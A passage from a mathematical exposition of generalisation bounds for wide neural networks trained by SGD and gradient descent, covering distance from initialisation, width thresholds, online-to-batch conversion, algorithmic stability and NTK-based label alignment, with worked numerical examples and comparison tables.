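Convexity means that gₜ · (Wₜ − W*) is at least ℓₜ(Wₜ) − ℓₜ(W*). The gradient has length at most L, so

‖Wₜ₊₁ − W*‖² ≤ ‖Wₜ − W*‖² − 2ηℓₜ(Wₜ) + 2ηℓₜ(W*) + η²L².

The loss ℓₜ(Wₜ) is never negative, so we can drop it. (Keeping it bounds the losses along the path, which leads to a proof for fresh examples without uniform convergence.) Adding up the T steps gives

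‖W_T − W*‖² ≤ ‖W₀ − W*‖² + 2ηΣℓₜ(W*) + η²L²T.

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, and the distance from W₀ to W_T is at most the distance from W₀ to W* plus the distance from W* to W_T. Therefore

‖W_T − W₀‖ ≤ 2‖W* − W₀‖ + √(2ηΣℓₜ(W*)) + ηL√T.

The steps now contribute ηL√T instead of ηLT. With L = 1, n = T = 10,000, η = 1/√n = 0.01 and a comparator with zero loss at distance 1, the sharper bound on the radius is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, while the crude bound is 100. Nine passes at the same step size raise the sharper bound to 5 and the crude bound to 900.

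The example makes two favourable assumptions, that the comparator has zero loss and that it is at distance 1. If the comparator's average loss is 0.01, the radius for one pass rises to 4.4, and if it is 0.1, the radius rises to 7.5. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), is zero only when y·f(x) is at least 1, and the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so a network that starts at zero output cannot have a zero-loss comparator closer than distance 1. With a comparator at distance 10, the radius is 21.

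This argument limits the total displacement, so it puts the network in the Frobenius ball rather than the per-neuron ball. Bounding the generalisation gap therefore requires results for the Frobenius ball, which either contain a logarithm of the width or assume that the network is close to its linearisation.

### Why near-convexity needs width

The loss is not convex in the hidden weights. The hinge and logistic losses are convex functions of the output, but the output is a curved function of the weights, which can make the loss bend downwards. For smooth activations, the output's curvature shrinks as the network widens, because its matrix of second derivatives has a spectral norm of at most β/√m, where β again limits how fast the activation's slope changes.

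The convexity inequality then holds with an error of at most Lβ‖Wₜ − W*‖²/(2√m) at each step. If SGD stays within a distance R of W*, the errors over T steps add at most

ηT · LβR²/√m

to the squared distance. In the example with radius 3, β = 1 and R² = 3, this is at most 1 once the width reaches 90,000. The squared distance from W* then never exceeds 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which confirms the assumption about R, and the total displacement is at most 1 + √3, or about 2.7.

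So the radius of 3 still holds in a network with 90,000 neurons. The earlier bound for smooth activations, B/√n + βB²/(2√m), gives a complexity of 0.045 for the Frobenius ball. With δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.105.

This argument requires a width of at least (LβR²ηT)² but sets no minimum sample size. With one pass and η = 1/√n, the required width is proportional to n, and a million examples would need 9 million neurons. In narrower networks the proof fails, but SGD may still stay close to W₀, and the fixed-training-time theorem still applies.

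The logistic loss removes most of this difficulty because its slope is never larger in size than its value, so the downward curvature shrinks as the network fits the data. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (2023) calls this "self-bounded weak convexity". For inputs of length at most 1, the training loss's downward curvature is at most β/√m times its current value.

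To see what this does to the threshold, return to the term −2ηℓₜ(Wₜ) that the convex argument dropped. For η ≤ 1, half of it cancels the squared step η²‖gₜ‖², because the squared gradient is also at most ℓₜ(Wₜ). The other half cancels the error from curvature if

m ≥ β²R⁴.

For β = 1 and R = 10, the threshold is 10,000 neurons. The number of steps, T, now affects it only through R. The logistic loss falls exponentially as y·f(x) increases. If moving the weights in some direction raises y·f(x) by γ per unit of distance on every example, a comparator at a distance of order (ln T)/γ has a total loss of order 1 over the T steps. R then grows like ln T, and the threshold grows like (ln T)⁴.

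### The ReLU, and a return to the per-neuron ball

The ReLU has no finite β, so Ji and Telgarsky replace the network at each step with a linear function of the weights. Each piece of the ReLU is a straight line through the origin, so the network's output at Wₜ equals the inner product of Wₜ with the output's gradient there. Holding that gradient fixed and letting the weights vary gives the linear function. Its loss is convex in the weights and has the same value and gradient at Wₜ as the true loss, so the distance argument works exactly, at any width.

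The difficulty moves to the comparator, which must now have low loss under a different linear function at every step. Ji and Telgarsky assume that the limiting NTK separates the two classes with a margin γ. They use this to construct a direction U that moves each neuron by at most 1/√m and, at a large enough width, raises y·f(x) by nearly γ on every training example under the linearisation at W₀. Their comparator is W₀ + λU, with

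λ = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ,

where ε is here the target for the average training loss. Neurons that switch on or off during training can spoil this comparator. Few neurons switch if the network is wide and each neuron moves only a little.

The same direction U also limits how far individual neurons move. At each step, a neuron moves by at most η/√m times the size of the loss's slope. The sum of these slopes can't be large, for a reason that goes back to the 1962 analysis of the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Each step makes progress along U roughly in proportion to γ times the slope, so a large sum would require a large total displacement, which the comparator argument rules out. Ji and Telgarsky obtain

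‖wⱼ,ₜ − wⱼ,₀‖ ≤ 4λ/(γ√m) for every neuron j.

This is the per-neuron ball with B = 4λ/γ, so its complexity bound applies without any logarithm of the width.

The comparator's low loss and the neurons' closeness to their starting values depend on each other, so the proof avoids circularity by considering the first step at which a neuron leaves the ball. Until that step the comparator has low loss, which implies that no neuron could have left. Ji and Telgarsky use this argument to prove that the neurons stay inside the ball for gradient descent on the whole training set, and they extend it to SGD on fresh examples.

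### The width thresholds in the literature

In their review of earlier work, Ji and Telgarsky report that two 2019 papers, one by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi and one by Song and Yang, lowered Du and colleagues' threshold of order n⁶, but the new thresholds were still polynomial in n.

For classification with target error ε, Cao and Gu required 1/ε¹⁴ neurons per layer for deep ReLU networks, and Nitanda and Suzuki required 1/ε² neurons for two-layer networks with smooth activations. Ji and Telgarsky's width threshold is polylogarithmic. The table uses the same ε, and λ₀ is again the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix.

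| Work | Setting | Width required, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU, squared loss | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) |
| Cao and Gu | Deep, ReLU, logistic loss | 1/ε¹⁴ |
| Nitanda and Suzuki | Two layers, smooth, logistic loss | 1/ε² |
| Ji and Telgarsky | Two layers, ReLU, logistic loss | (ln(n/δ) + ln(1/ε)²)/γ⁸ |
| Fixed training time | Two layers, Lipschitz activation and loss | None |

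The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because the fixed-training-time theorem does not promise a low training loss.

The width threshold grows only polylogarithmically with n, but it can still be very large. Ji and Telgarsky's full condition is m ≥ 4096λ²/γ⁶. The margin γ can be at most 1/2, because only half of the starting neurons are active on a given input. Even at γ = 1/2, with n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 1.4 billion neurons, and the ball it guarantees has B = 589, far too large for a useful bound with 10,000 examples. At γ = 0.1, the required width is about 5.5 × 10¹⁴. Raising n from 10,000 to a million increases the threshold by only 18%, whereas n⁶ increases by a factor of 10¹².

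The width threshold can also become polynomial in n again through the margin γ. Ji and Telgarsky prove that for random labels, γ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, so the factor 1/γ⁸ is at least of order n⁴. For real labels, the threshold is low only if the kernel separates the classes well.

Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable for this kind of proof. Ji and Telgarsky give an example with d-dimensional inputs in which only two coordinates determine the label and γ is at least of order 1/d. If d is at least 20 and the width is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability 1/2 no movement of the weights separates the classes under the linearisation at W₀. For d = 10,002, this applies to widths up to 25. Gradient descent might still solve the problem at these widths, but a proof would have to go beyond the linearisation.

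### When the radius is known only after training

All these radii are worst-case limits, and the actual displacement may be much smaller. Whoever trained the network can measure it if they kept W₀ or the random seed that produced it. For the per-neuron ball, the measured radius is √m times the largest distance any neuron moved, so one neuron that moved unusually far can determine it.

The earlier device of proving the bound for several radii at once works for any list r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on chosen before seeing the data. Giving the k-th radius a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)) makes the total exactly δ. If rₖ is the smallest radius on the list that covers the measured one, then

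gap ≤ 2Lrₖ/√n + √((ln(1/δ) + ln(k(k + 1)))/(2n)).

If the radii are 1, 2, 4 and so on, rounding a measured radius r above 1 up to the next one at most doubles the main term. The index k grows like log₂ r, so the extra term inside the square root grows only like log log r.

With a measured radius of 3, n = 10,000, L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound would be 0.075 if we had known the radius in advance. If the radii on the list double each time, we round 3 up to 4 and the bound is 0.099. If they grow by 10% each time, we round up to only 3.14 and the bound falls to 0.085. Although 3.14 is the thirteenth radius on the list, which raises the bound, the smaller rounding lowers it by more.

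One of the bounds that Lei and Xie compare with their own uses steps of a fixed size. For a path norm κ measured from zero, it replaces κ with κ + 1 and contains the logarithm of 2(κ + 1)(κ + 2)/δ. Adding 1 makes little difference when the norm is large, but it multiplies a norm of 0.02 by about 50, so a list of radii intended for small displacements should start well below 1.

### How far trained networks have moved

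An early study by Nagarajan and Kolter measured the distance from initialisation in networks with four hidden layers of equal width. They trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, using SGD with batches of 64. They stopped each run when it reached a chosen fit, so a fixed training time doesn't explain what they found. In one experiment, training continued until the network's output for the correct class was at least 10 above every other output on at least 99% of the MNIST data.

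As width grew, the distance from W₀ mostly stayed constant or fell, though in some runs with very wide networks it rose slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of the width. It also rose with the proportion of randomly changed labels, and more steeply when there were more training examples. Unlike the number of weights, the distance therefore depends on whether the labels are real or random. It also grew with the number of training examples, which affects the size of the resulting bounds.

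Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a limit on this distance could give a bound that does not grow with width. They proved that it can for networks whose activations are linear. For D layers of weights and a total distance of at most r from a random start, the complexity is of order

D · cᴰ · (r + 1)ᴰ/√n

for inputs of length at most 1, up to logarithms, where c is also constant up to logarithms. The proof removes one layer at a time. Each layer can multiply the complexity by at most its spectral norm, which is no more than r plus the spectral norm of its starting weights. With the initialisation they used, the starting norms do not grow with width.

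They treated the linear case as a first check, because they saw no hope of a width-free bound for non-linear activations if the linear case had none. The bound grows quickly with depth. With five layers of weights and r = 3, the factor (r + 1)ᴰ alone is 1,024.

They left open whether the result extends to non-linear networks and why training keeps the distance independent of width. The later bounds for the Frobenius ball extend the result to non-linear networks with two layers, up to logarithms of the width. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem explains why the distance stays independent of width when the data have a positive margin and the width is above the theorem's threshold.

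In recent measurements, the distance from initialisation depends on the training method but not noticeably on width. Lei and Xie trained two-layer ReLU networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden neurons to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and the path norm of the displacement was insensitive to width across this range. However, training was short. Each run ended once the training error fell below 0.1 or after 20 passes, with a step size starting at 0.001. Twenty passes took about 1,020 steps, which gives a training time (step size times number of steps) of about 1, or 10 with full allowance for their momentum of 0.9. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about networks trained for much longer.

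Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, kept training much deeper networks after they fit every training example. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on small pictures of clothing with a step size of 0.01. The distance from initialisation levelled off with momentum SGD once training accuracy reached 100%, but kept growing with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. The two networks still had similar test errors.

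The derivation above suggests why. Under SGD, the sum of the loss's slopes limits how far a neuron can move. With a loss such as the logistic, these slopes shrink once the network fits the data. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so its steps need not shrink as the gradients do.

The fixed-training-time theorem also fails under this rescaling. With Adam, each weight typically moves by about η per step, whatever the width, so the total movement per step can be about η√(md) instead of ηL. With η = 0.001, d = 784 and 10,000 neurons, that is 2.8 per step, compared with at most 0.001 for SGD with L = 1. A single Adam step can therefore exceed the allowance of B = 2, unless the step size shrinks as the network widens.

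## Can the result be proved without uniform convergence?

Yes, there are two ways to prove it, and both follow the path of training instead of bounding the gap between training and test loss for every network in a ball. If SGD uses each example only once, each step tests the current weights on an example that had no influence on them. If SGD goes over the data repeatedly, we can bound how much the final weights would change if we replaced one example. In both proofs, the sample size needed does not depend on the width m, although the network must be wide enough for the loss to be nearly convex.

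### One pass over the data

At step t, SGD computes the loss ℓₜ(Wₜ) of the current weights Wₜ on example t and then updates the weights. In a single pass, Wₜ depends only on the examples before t, so ℓₜ(Wₜ) on average equals the expected loss of Wₜ.

For a convex loss, we have already bounded how much each step changes SGD's squared distance from the comparator W*. That argument dropped the term −2ηℓₜ(Wₜ), which we now keep. When we add up n steps, all the distances cancel except the first and the last, and we can drop the last because it is never negative. Writing R for the distance from W₀ to W* and dividing by 2ηn gives

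(1/n) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ) ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓₜ(W*) + R²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2.

The step size η = R/(L√n) makes the last two terms equal, and they sum to LR/√n. SGD's regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds the comparator's, so LR/√n bounds the average regret.

Nothing so far involves probability. The inequality holds for any sequence of examples and for every W* at distance R. Probability enters only when we average over the draw of the data, a step known as online-to-batch conversion. If we fix W* in advance, then

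average expected loss along the path ≤ expected loss of W* + LR/√n.

With L = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, 100 examples are enough for the last term. With R = 10, it takes 10,000. This is the standard theorem used to show that SGD succeeds in Magen and Shamir's example, where uniform convergence fails.

The theorem bounds the expected loss directly, without a separate bound on the generalisation gap. It is also consistent with the random-label experiments. If the labels are coin flips, every W* has an expected logistic loss of at least 0.69, so the theorem's bound is no better than the loss from guessing.

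The guarantee covers the average loss over the path, so it applies to a weight setting picked at random from W₁, …, Wₙ. The final weights could in principle have a higher loss than this average. If the loss is convex in the weights, averaging the weights also works.

A guarantee that holds with high probability requires more examples. Suppose SGD trains with the hinge loss, which is at least 1 whenever the network makes a mistake, and the comparator has zero loss on every example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error rate along the path is then at most LR/√n + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n). For L = R = 1 and δ = 0.01, about 1,630 examples bring the bound down to 0.1.

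The logistic loss allows a faster rate. With η = 1, half of the term 2ηℓₜ(Wₜ) again cancels the squared step, and the same sum gives

average expected loss along the path ≤ 2 · (expected loss of W*) + R²/n.

For R = 10, the last term reaches 0.1 after 1,000 examples instead of 10,000. The bound also doubles the comparator's loss, but this matters little if some network fits the data almost perfectly.

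In a neural network the loss is only nearly convex. For a smooth activation, the curvature adds at most LβQ/(2√m) to the bound, where Q is the largest squared distance between SGD's weights and W*. In the case with 100 examples, β = 1 and a comparator that has zero loss, Q is at most 3, so the curvature adds at most 0.01 once the network has 22,500 neurons. As before, the width threshold grows in proportion to n, but the sample size needed does not depend on the width.

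The argument fails on a second pass over the data. By then SGD has adjusted the weights to example t, so the loss on that example is a poor estimate of the loss on new data.

### Cao and Gu's theorem for deep ReLU networks

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, extended the one-pass argument to ReLU networks of any depth. SGD trains every layer with the logistic loss on inputs of length 1, then returns one of the n weight settings at random.

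Their weights are about √m times smaller than the ones used here, and they multiply the output by √m to compensate. For two layers, a displacement of R/√m in their scaling corresponds to a displacement of R in the hidden weights here. Their step size becomes a small constant times R/√n, as in the convex argument.

They compare SGD with a reference class of functions

f₀(x) + (gradient of the output at W₀) · U,

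where U is any set of weight changes whose Frobenius norm is at most R in each layer. These are the functions that the linearisation can reach within distance R of the start. Cao and Gu call them neural tangent random features, because the gradients at random starting weights serve as fixed features and U only sets their coefficients. For two layers, the class is richer than those in two earlier analyses, which compared the network only with functions obtained by adjusting the output weights.

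For any R and any δ up to 1/e, if the width is above a threshold, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error rate ≤ min over f in the class of (4/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢf(xᵢ)) + O( DR/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

where D is the number of layers and the error rate is the average over the random choice of weight setting.

The first term measures how well the best function in the reference class fits the training data. Its factor of 4 converts logistic loss into mistakes, though 1.44 would be enough, since the logistic loss is at least 0.69 on every mistake. The second term, DR/√n, comes from the regret. The last term is needed for the guarantee to hold with high probability.

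The regret inequality holds for every comparator at once, so the best function can be chosen after seeing the training data without uniform convergence. R limits this freedom, because a larger class makes the first term smaller but the second larger. Fitting random labels on orthogonal inputs takes an R of order √n, so DR/√n no longer shrinks as n grows.

If a fixed R makes the first term small, the error rate falls as 1/√n and the width does not appear. The threshold, however, is

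m ≥ poly(R, D) · n⁷ · ln(1/δ),

up to logarithms. For 1,000 examples, n⁷ is 10²¹.

The seventh power comes from the error in treating a ReLU network as linear. Within a distance r of W₀, this error is of order r^(4/3)/m^(1/6), as in the earlier analysis of neurons that switch on or off. Cao and Gu bound r by adding up the lengths of all n steps as if they pointed in the same direction, so r is of order R√n. For the error to be no larger than R/√n, m^(1/6) must be at least of order n^(7/6), so m must be at least of order n⁷.

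The comparator argument from the previous section would instead give a radius of order R, if the comparator's average loss is no more than about R/√n. The same calculation then gives a width threshold of n³, or 10⁹ for 1,000 examples. Much of the original threshold therefore comes from a crude bound on how far SGD travels, and Cao and Gu list a better width condition as future work.

The theorem also improves on an earlier result by the same two researchers. They had assumed that random ReLU features separate the classes with a margin γ, and needed a number of examples of order 1/ε⁴ to reach an error rate of ε. Under the same assumption, moving only the output weights by a distance of order 2ᴰ/γ, up to logarithms, fits the training data well enough to make the first term negligible. The error rate is then of order 2ᴰ/(γ√n), so the sample size needed is of order

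4ᴰ/(γ²ε²).

For ε = 0.01, replacing 1/ε⁴ with 1/ε² saves a factor of 10,000.

### Repeated passes and algorithmic stability

Most networks see each training example many times. Suppose we train once on the original n examples and once more after replacing example i with a new one from the same distribution. Call the resulting weights W and W⁽ⁱ⁾. The new example played no part in training W, so the loss of W on it is on average the expected loss. It did help to train W⁽ⁱ⁾, so the loss of W⁽ⁱ⁾ on it is on average a training loss. Averaging over i therefore gives

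expected gap = average over i of [ loss of W on the new example − loss of W⁽ⁱ⁾ on the new example ].

For an L-Lipschitz loss, the right-hand side is at most L times the average distance between W and W⁽ⁱ⁾. The generalisation gap is therefore small if training has algorithmic stability, meaning that replacing one example barely changes the trained weights.

For a convex and smooth loss, the distance is easy to bound. A small gradient step on the same example never moves two sets of weights further apart. Only the replaced example can separate the two runs. Each time SGD uses it, the distance grows by at most 2ηL, and over T steps SGD uses it T/n times on average. The distance is therefore at most 2LηT/n on average, and with τ = ηT,

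expected gap ≤ 2L²τ/n.

The theorem for a fixed training time had 2L²τ/√n in the same place. For L = 1, τ = 100 and 10,000 examples, that term is 2, which makes the bound vacuous, while the stability bound is 0.02. The stability argument therefore removes the difficulty that arose when the training time grew like √n.

*Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) traces this kind of analysis for gradient descent to a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. For non-convex losses, that paper's analysis needed step sizes that shrink like 1/t, which is too fast to guarantee a low training loss.

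### How width keeps the two runs together

In a non-convex landscape, a gradient step can drive two nearby sets of weights apart, as when two balls roll down opposite sides of a ridge. How fast they separate depends on how sharply the loss curves downwards. For the two-layer network with a smooth activation, the downward curvature is at most Lβ/√m, so each step stretches the distance by a factor of at most 1 + ηLβ/√m. Over the whole of training, the stretching multiplies the earlier bound by no more than

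exp(Lβτ/√m).

Once the width reaches (Lβτ)², this factor is at most e, and the expected gap is at most 2eL²τ/n. With L = β = 1, τ = 100 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.054 at width 10,000 and 0.022 at width 1,000,000. The bound is smaller for a wider network because its loss is closer to convex.

*Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* reports a similar 2021 result by Richards and Rabbat, with a width of order T² and a gap of order T/n. The argument works for both SGD and full-batch gradient descent. It does not work for the ReLU, whose slope jumps, so two sets of weights on either side of the jump can receive very different gradients however close they are.

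Richards and Kuzborskij studied the squared loss, with bounded, smooth activations and gradient descent on the whole training set. The squared loss is steeper where the error is larger, so the downward curvature can grow with the distance between two sets of weights. That distance is at most of order √(ηT), and each step stretches it by a factor of at most about 1 + η√(ηT/m). Keeping the total stretching bounded requires a width of order (ηT)³. Their main condition is a width of order (ηT)⁵, because curvature also enters their bound on the training loss.

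If some network at distance R from the starting weights W₀ fits the training data perfectly, and ηT is at most n, the expected generalisation gap is of order R²/n. Without label noise, the expected loss is of order R²/(ηT). With a constant step size and T = n^α steps, where α is at most 1, the loss falls as R²/n^α, and the width must be of order n^(5α). For 1,000 examples, α = 1 requires about 10¹⁵ neurons. Reducing α to 1/2 lowers this to about 3 × 10⁷, but the loss then falls more slowly with n. The result holds for any starting weights, random or not.

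*Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, by Wang, Lei and colleagues, lowers the width condition from (ηT)⁵ to (ηT)³ and varies the factor in front of the network between 1/√m and 1/m. If the best weights have norm at most 1, a rate of 1/√n requires a width of order n^1.5 with the factor 1/√m, but only n^0.75 with 1/m, so the second network could have fewer neurons than there are examples. However, assuming that the best weights have norm at most 1 is much stronger with the factor 1/m. Moving the weights by a distance of 1 then changes the output by at most 1/√m, so weights of norm 1 can represent only very small functions.

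### Removing the training time from the threshold

The logistic loss gives much lower width thresholds, as it did for the distance from W₀. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* studies the same two-layer network as here, with a smooth activation. In its analysis, the stretching at each step and the average push from the replaced example are both proportional to the current training loss, so both shrink as the network fits the data.

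Suppose there are weights at distance R from W₀ with a training loss of at most 1/T. The sum of the training losses over all T steps, multiplied by η, is then at most of order R². The total stretching is bounded once m is of order R⁴, and the total push is of order R²/n. For inputs of length at most 1 and a 1-Lipschitz activation, the theorem is

expected gap ≤ 24R²/n if m ≥ 4096β²R⁴.

With R = 10 and β = 1, 24,000 examples give a gap of 0.1 once the network has 41 million neurons. The proof shows that the weights stay within 4R of their initial values. If we applied the uniform bound to a ball of that size, we would need 640,000 examples to bring its main term, 2LB/√n, down to 0.1.

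If the kernel at initialisation separates the data with margin γ, and the network's initial outputs are bounded by C, then R is at most (2C + ln T)/γ. With T of order n, the expected loss on new data is of order 1/(γ²n) and the width threshold is of order 1/γ⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and Telgarsky's uniform convergence bound gives 1/(γ²√n) for the loss and 1/γ⁸ for the width, but it applies to the ReLU and holds with high probability.

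*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) extended the argument to deep networks with smooth activations. With D hidden layers, the width threshold grows as 1/γ^(6D+4), and the rate contains a factor exponential in D. For γ = 0.1 and five hidden layers, 1/γ^(6D+4) is 10³⁴.

They also give a version that one can evaluate from a training curve:

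expected gap ≤ (2.2/n) · (sum of the training losses over all steps).

For example, 1,000 steps with an average loss of 0.2 on 12,000 examples would give 0.037. On MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), this quantity roughly tracked the measured gap in networks with two hidden layers. Taheri and colleagues warn that it was not a verified bound in those experiments, because they could not check the width condition and used one run instead of averaging over training sets.

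### Where 1/n replaces 1/√n

The faster rate requires a network that fits the distribution almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues bound the excess of the expected loss over its smallest possible value, ℓ*. With the factor 1/√m, their bound is, up to constants,

τℓ*/n + R²/τ,

where R is now the distance from W₀ to the best weights. Longer training reduces the second term but increases the first, because the network goes on responding to the noise in individual examples. If ℓ* is positive, the best τ is of order √n and so the excess is of order 1/√n. If ℓ* is zero, the first term vanishes, and training for a time of order n gives R²/n. With R = 10, ℓ* = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the formula gives 0.063 at the best stopping time, compared with 0.01 when ℓ* is zero and τ = n.

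Taheri and colleagues find the same pattern in deep networks. With noisy data, their rate is 1/√n after √n steps, and the width threshold rises from a power of ln n to n^(3D+3), which is n⁶ even with one hidden layer.

It would be wrong to credit the faster rate to stability alone. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* obtains 1/n for deep ReLU networks through Rademacher complexity, which is uniform convergence. For a smooth loss, a result by Srebro and colleagues bounds the gap, up to logarithms, constants and a term of order 1/n, by

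√(training loss) · complexity + complexity².

When the training loss is close to zero, only the squared term is left, and for a ball of fixed radius it is of order 1/n because the complexity is of order 1/√n. If the complexity is 0.1, this expression is 0.06 for a training loss of 0.25 and 0.01 for a training loss of zero. The paper also replaces the exponential dependence on depth with a polynomial one.

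The table compares the results up to constants and logarithms. GD means gradient descent on the whole training set. D is the number of layers for Cao and Gu, and the number of hidden layers in the last two rows.

| Work | Training | Network | Width threshold | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | SGD, one pass | Deep, ReLU | n⁷ | D/√n |
| Richards and Kuzborskij | GD, squared loss | Two layers, smooth | n^(5α) | 1/n^α, for α up to 1 |
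| Wang and colleagues | GD, squared loss | Two layers, smooth | (ηT)³ | 1/√n, or 1/n if ℓ* = 0 |
| *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* | GD, logistic loss | Two layers, smooth | 1/γ⁴ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Taheri and colleagues | GD, logistic loss | Deep, smooth | 1/γ^(6D+4) | exp(O(D))/(γ²n) |
| *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* | GD, logistic loss | Deep, ReLU | dD¹⁶/γ⁸ | D⁴(1 + γD²)/(γ²n) |

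Only the first row concerns SGD, although Wang and colleagues report that a 2022 paper by Lei and colleagues covers SGD for two-layer networks with smooth activations. The three stability papers on two-layer networks, and the one on deep networks, give bounds that hold on average over training sets, which is weaker than holding with probability 1 − δ. If the expected loss is 0.01 on average over training sets, Markov's inequality guarantees only that it is below 1 for at least 99% of them. Richards and Kuzborskij say it is unclear whether their result extends easily to a high-probability bound.

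### What n counts

A rate is hard to interpret without knowing which examples n counts and what the constants contain. In Nguwi and Privault's 1/√n rate, which they call "dimension-free", n is the number of independent test examples, so the rate describes how accurately a test set measures the loss of a finished network. It would be the same for a network that had memorised its training set, so it cannot be used to determine how many examples training needs.

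The constant in the bound also matters. In their simulations, the networks had 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, and training ran for 300 epochs. With the output weights frozen at total length 1, their formula does not include the width and gives a bound of about 0.40 for 5,000 test examples. When SGD trains both layers, the constant contains the sum of the input dimension and the width, multiplied by a factor that grows with training time, and the bound rises to about 13,000. The measured error fell at close to the predicted 1/√n rate in both cases, with fitted exponents of −0.51 and −0.54. But when both layers are trained, keeping the bound fixed as the network widens would eventually require n to grow with the square of the width.

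In Nguwi and Privault's slower bound, of order n^(−1/(d + k)) for k outputs, n can be the number of training examples. The stability bounds also hold when training reuses examples, but they shrink as 1/√n or 1/n because they measure how far one example can move the weights instead of covering every Lipschitz function of the data.

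## If width does not set the sample size, what does?

For an L-Lipschitz loss and weights within a distance B of W₀, the number of examples needed is of order (LB/ε)². The width m does not appear in this expression, but B does, and B depends on how far the weights must move to fit the task. If that distance levels off as the number of training examples n grows, enough data will make the bound small, but if it grows like √n, adding data will not shrink the bound.

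### The distance needed to fit the labels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, calculated the distance from the training data alone. They studied the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output signs, inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1. Gradient descent on the whole training set minimises the squared loss, and the hidden weights start small enough that the starting output is close to zero. In a wide enough network, the total displacement is then at most about

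√(yᵀH⁻¹y),

where y is the list of n labels and H is the n × n matrix of limiting NTK values between training inputs.

The linearisation shows where this formula comes from. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training gradients g(xᵢ) to the weights, so the final displacement has the form D = Σᵢ cᵢg(xᵢ). Fitting the labels requires D · g(xₖ) = yₖ for every example k. Since the inner products of the gradients are the entries of H, this means Hc = y, so c = H⁻¹y and

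‖D‖² = cᵀHc = yᵀH⁻¹y.

No shorter displacement fits the labels, because anything added to D at right angles to the gradients makes it longer without changing the outputs.

With B equal to this distance, the complexity is about B/√(2n). (The extra √2 arises because a ReLU gradient has length 0.71 rather than 1.) The trained network has almost no training loss, so the bound on the gap is also a bound on the expected loss. For a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1 that is zero on a perfect prediction, Arora and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

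expected loss ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + O(√(ln(n/(λ₀δ))/n)),

where λ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of H. The bound does not contain the width, but the theorem has a width threshold polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* objects that a positive λ₀ is a strong assumption, because the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the training set grows. The threshold therefore rises faster than the power of n alone suggests.

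### Why some labels are cheaper than others

Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of H and vᵢ its eigenvectors, each of length 1. Then, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* writes it,

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ.

Each eigenvector is a pattern of labels on the training set, and 1/λᵢ is the weight that pattern gets in the bound. Labels made up mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues therefore give a smaller bound.

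A case with two training examples shows this. If the angle between the inputs is θ, H has 1/2 on its diagonal and k = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π) off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1), which corresponds to equal labels and has eigenvalue 1/2 + k, and (1, −1), which corresponds to opposite labels and has eigenvalue 1/2 − k. With labels of ±1, the squared distance is therefore 2/(1/2 + k) for equal labels and 2/(1/2 − k) for opposite ones.

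| Angle between inputs | k | Distance, equal labels | Distance, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 60° | 0.167 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 1.44 | 7.56 |
| 1° | 0.497 | 1.42 | 26.5 |

Two nearly identical inputs have nearly identical gradients, so one movement of the weights can give both the same label. Giving them opposite labels means exploiting the tiny difference between their gradients, which requires moving the weights a long way.

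The eigenvalues also set the speed of training. Arora and colleagues show that each gradient step of size η multiplies the error along vᵢ by about 1 − ηλᵢ. For the two inputs 10 degrees apart and η = 1, the error takes 2 steps to fall below 1% of its starting value if the labels are equal and 130 steps if they are opposite. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues had observed slower training on random labels.

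Real labels tend to require fewer samples because similar inputs usually have similar labels. Marreddy and Liu (2026) make this precise with a two-example calculation in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*. Suppose the labels differ by at most a constant C times the distance between the inputs. As the angle θ between the inputs shrinks, the smaller eigenvalue falls in proportion to θ, but the squared projection of the labels onto its eigenvector falls at least as fast as θ². The sample size needed depends on the squared projection divided by the eigenvalue. For the kernel here, that ratio is at most about πC²θ, so it approaches zero instead of growing without bound.

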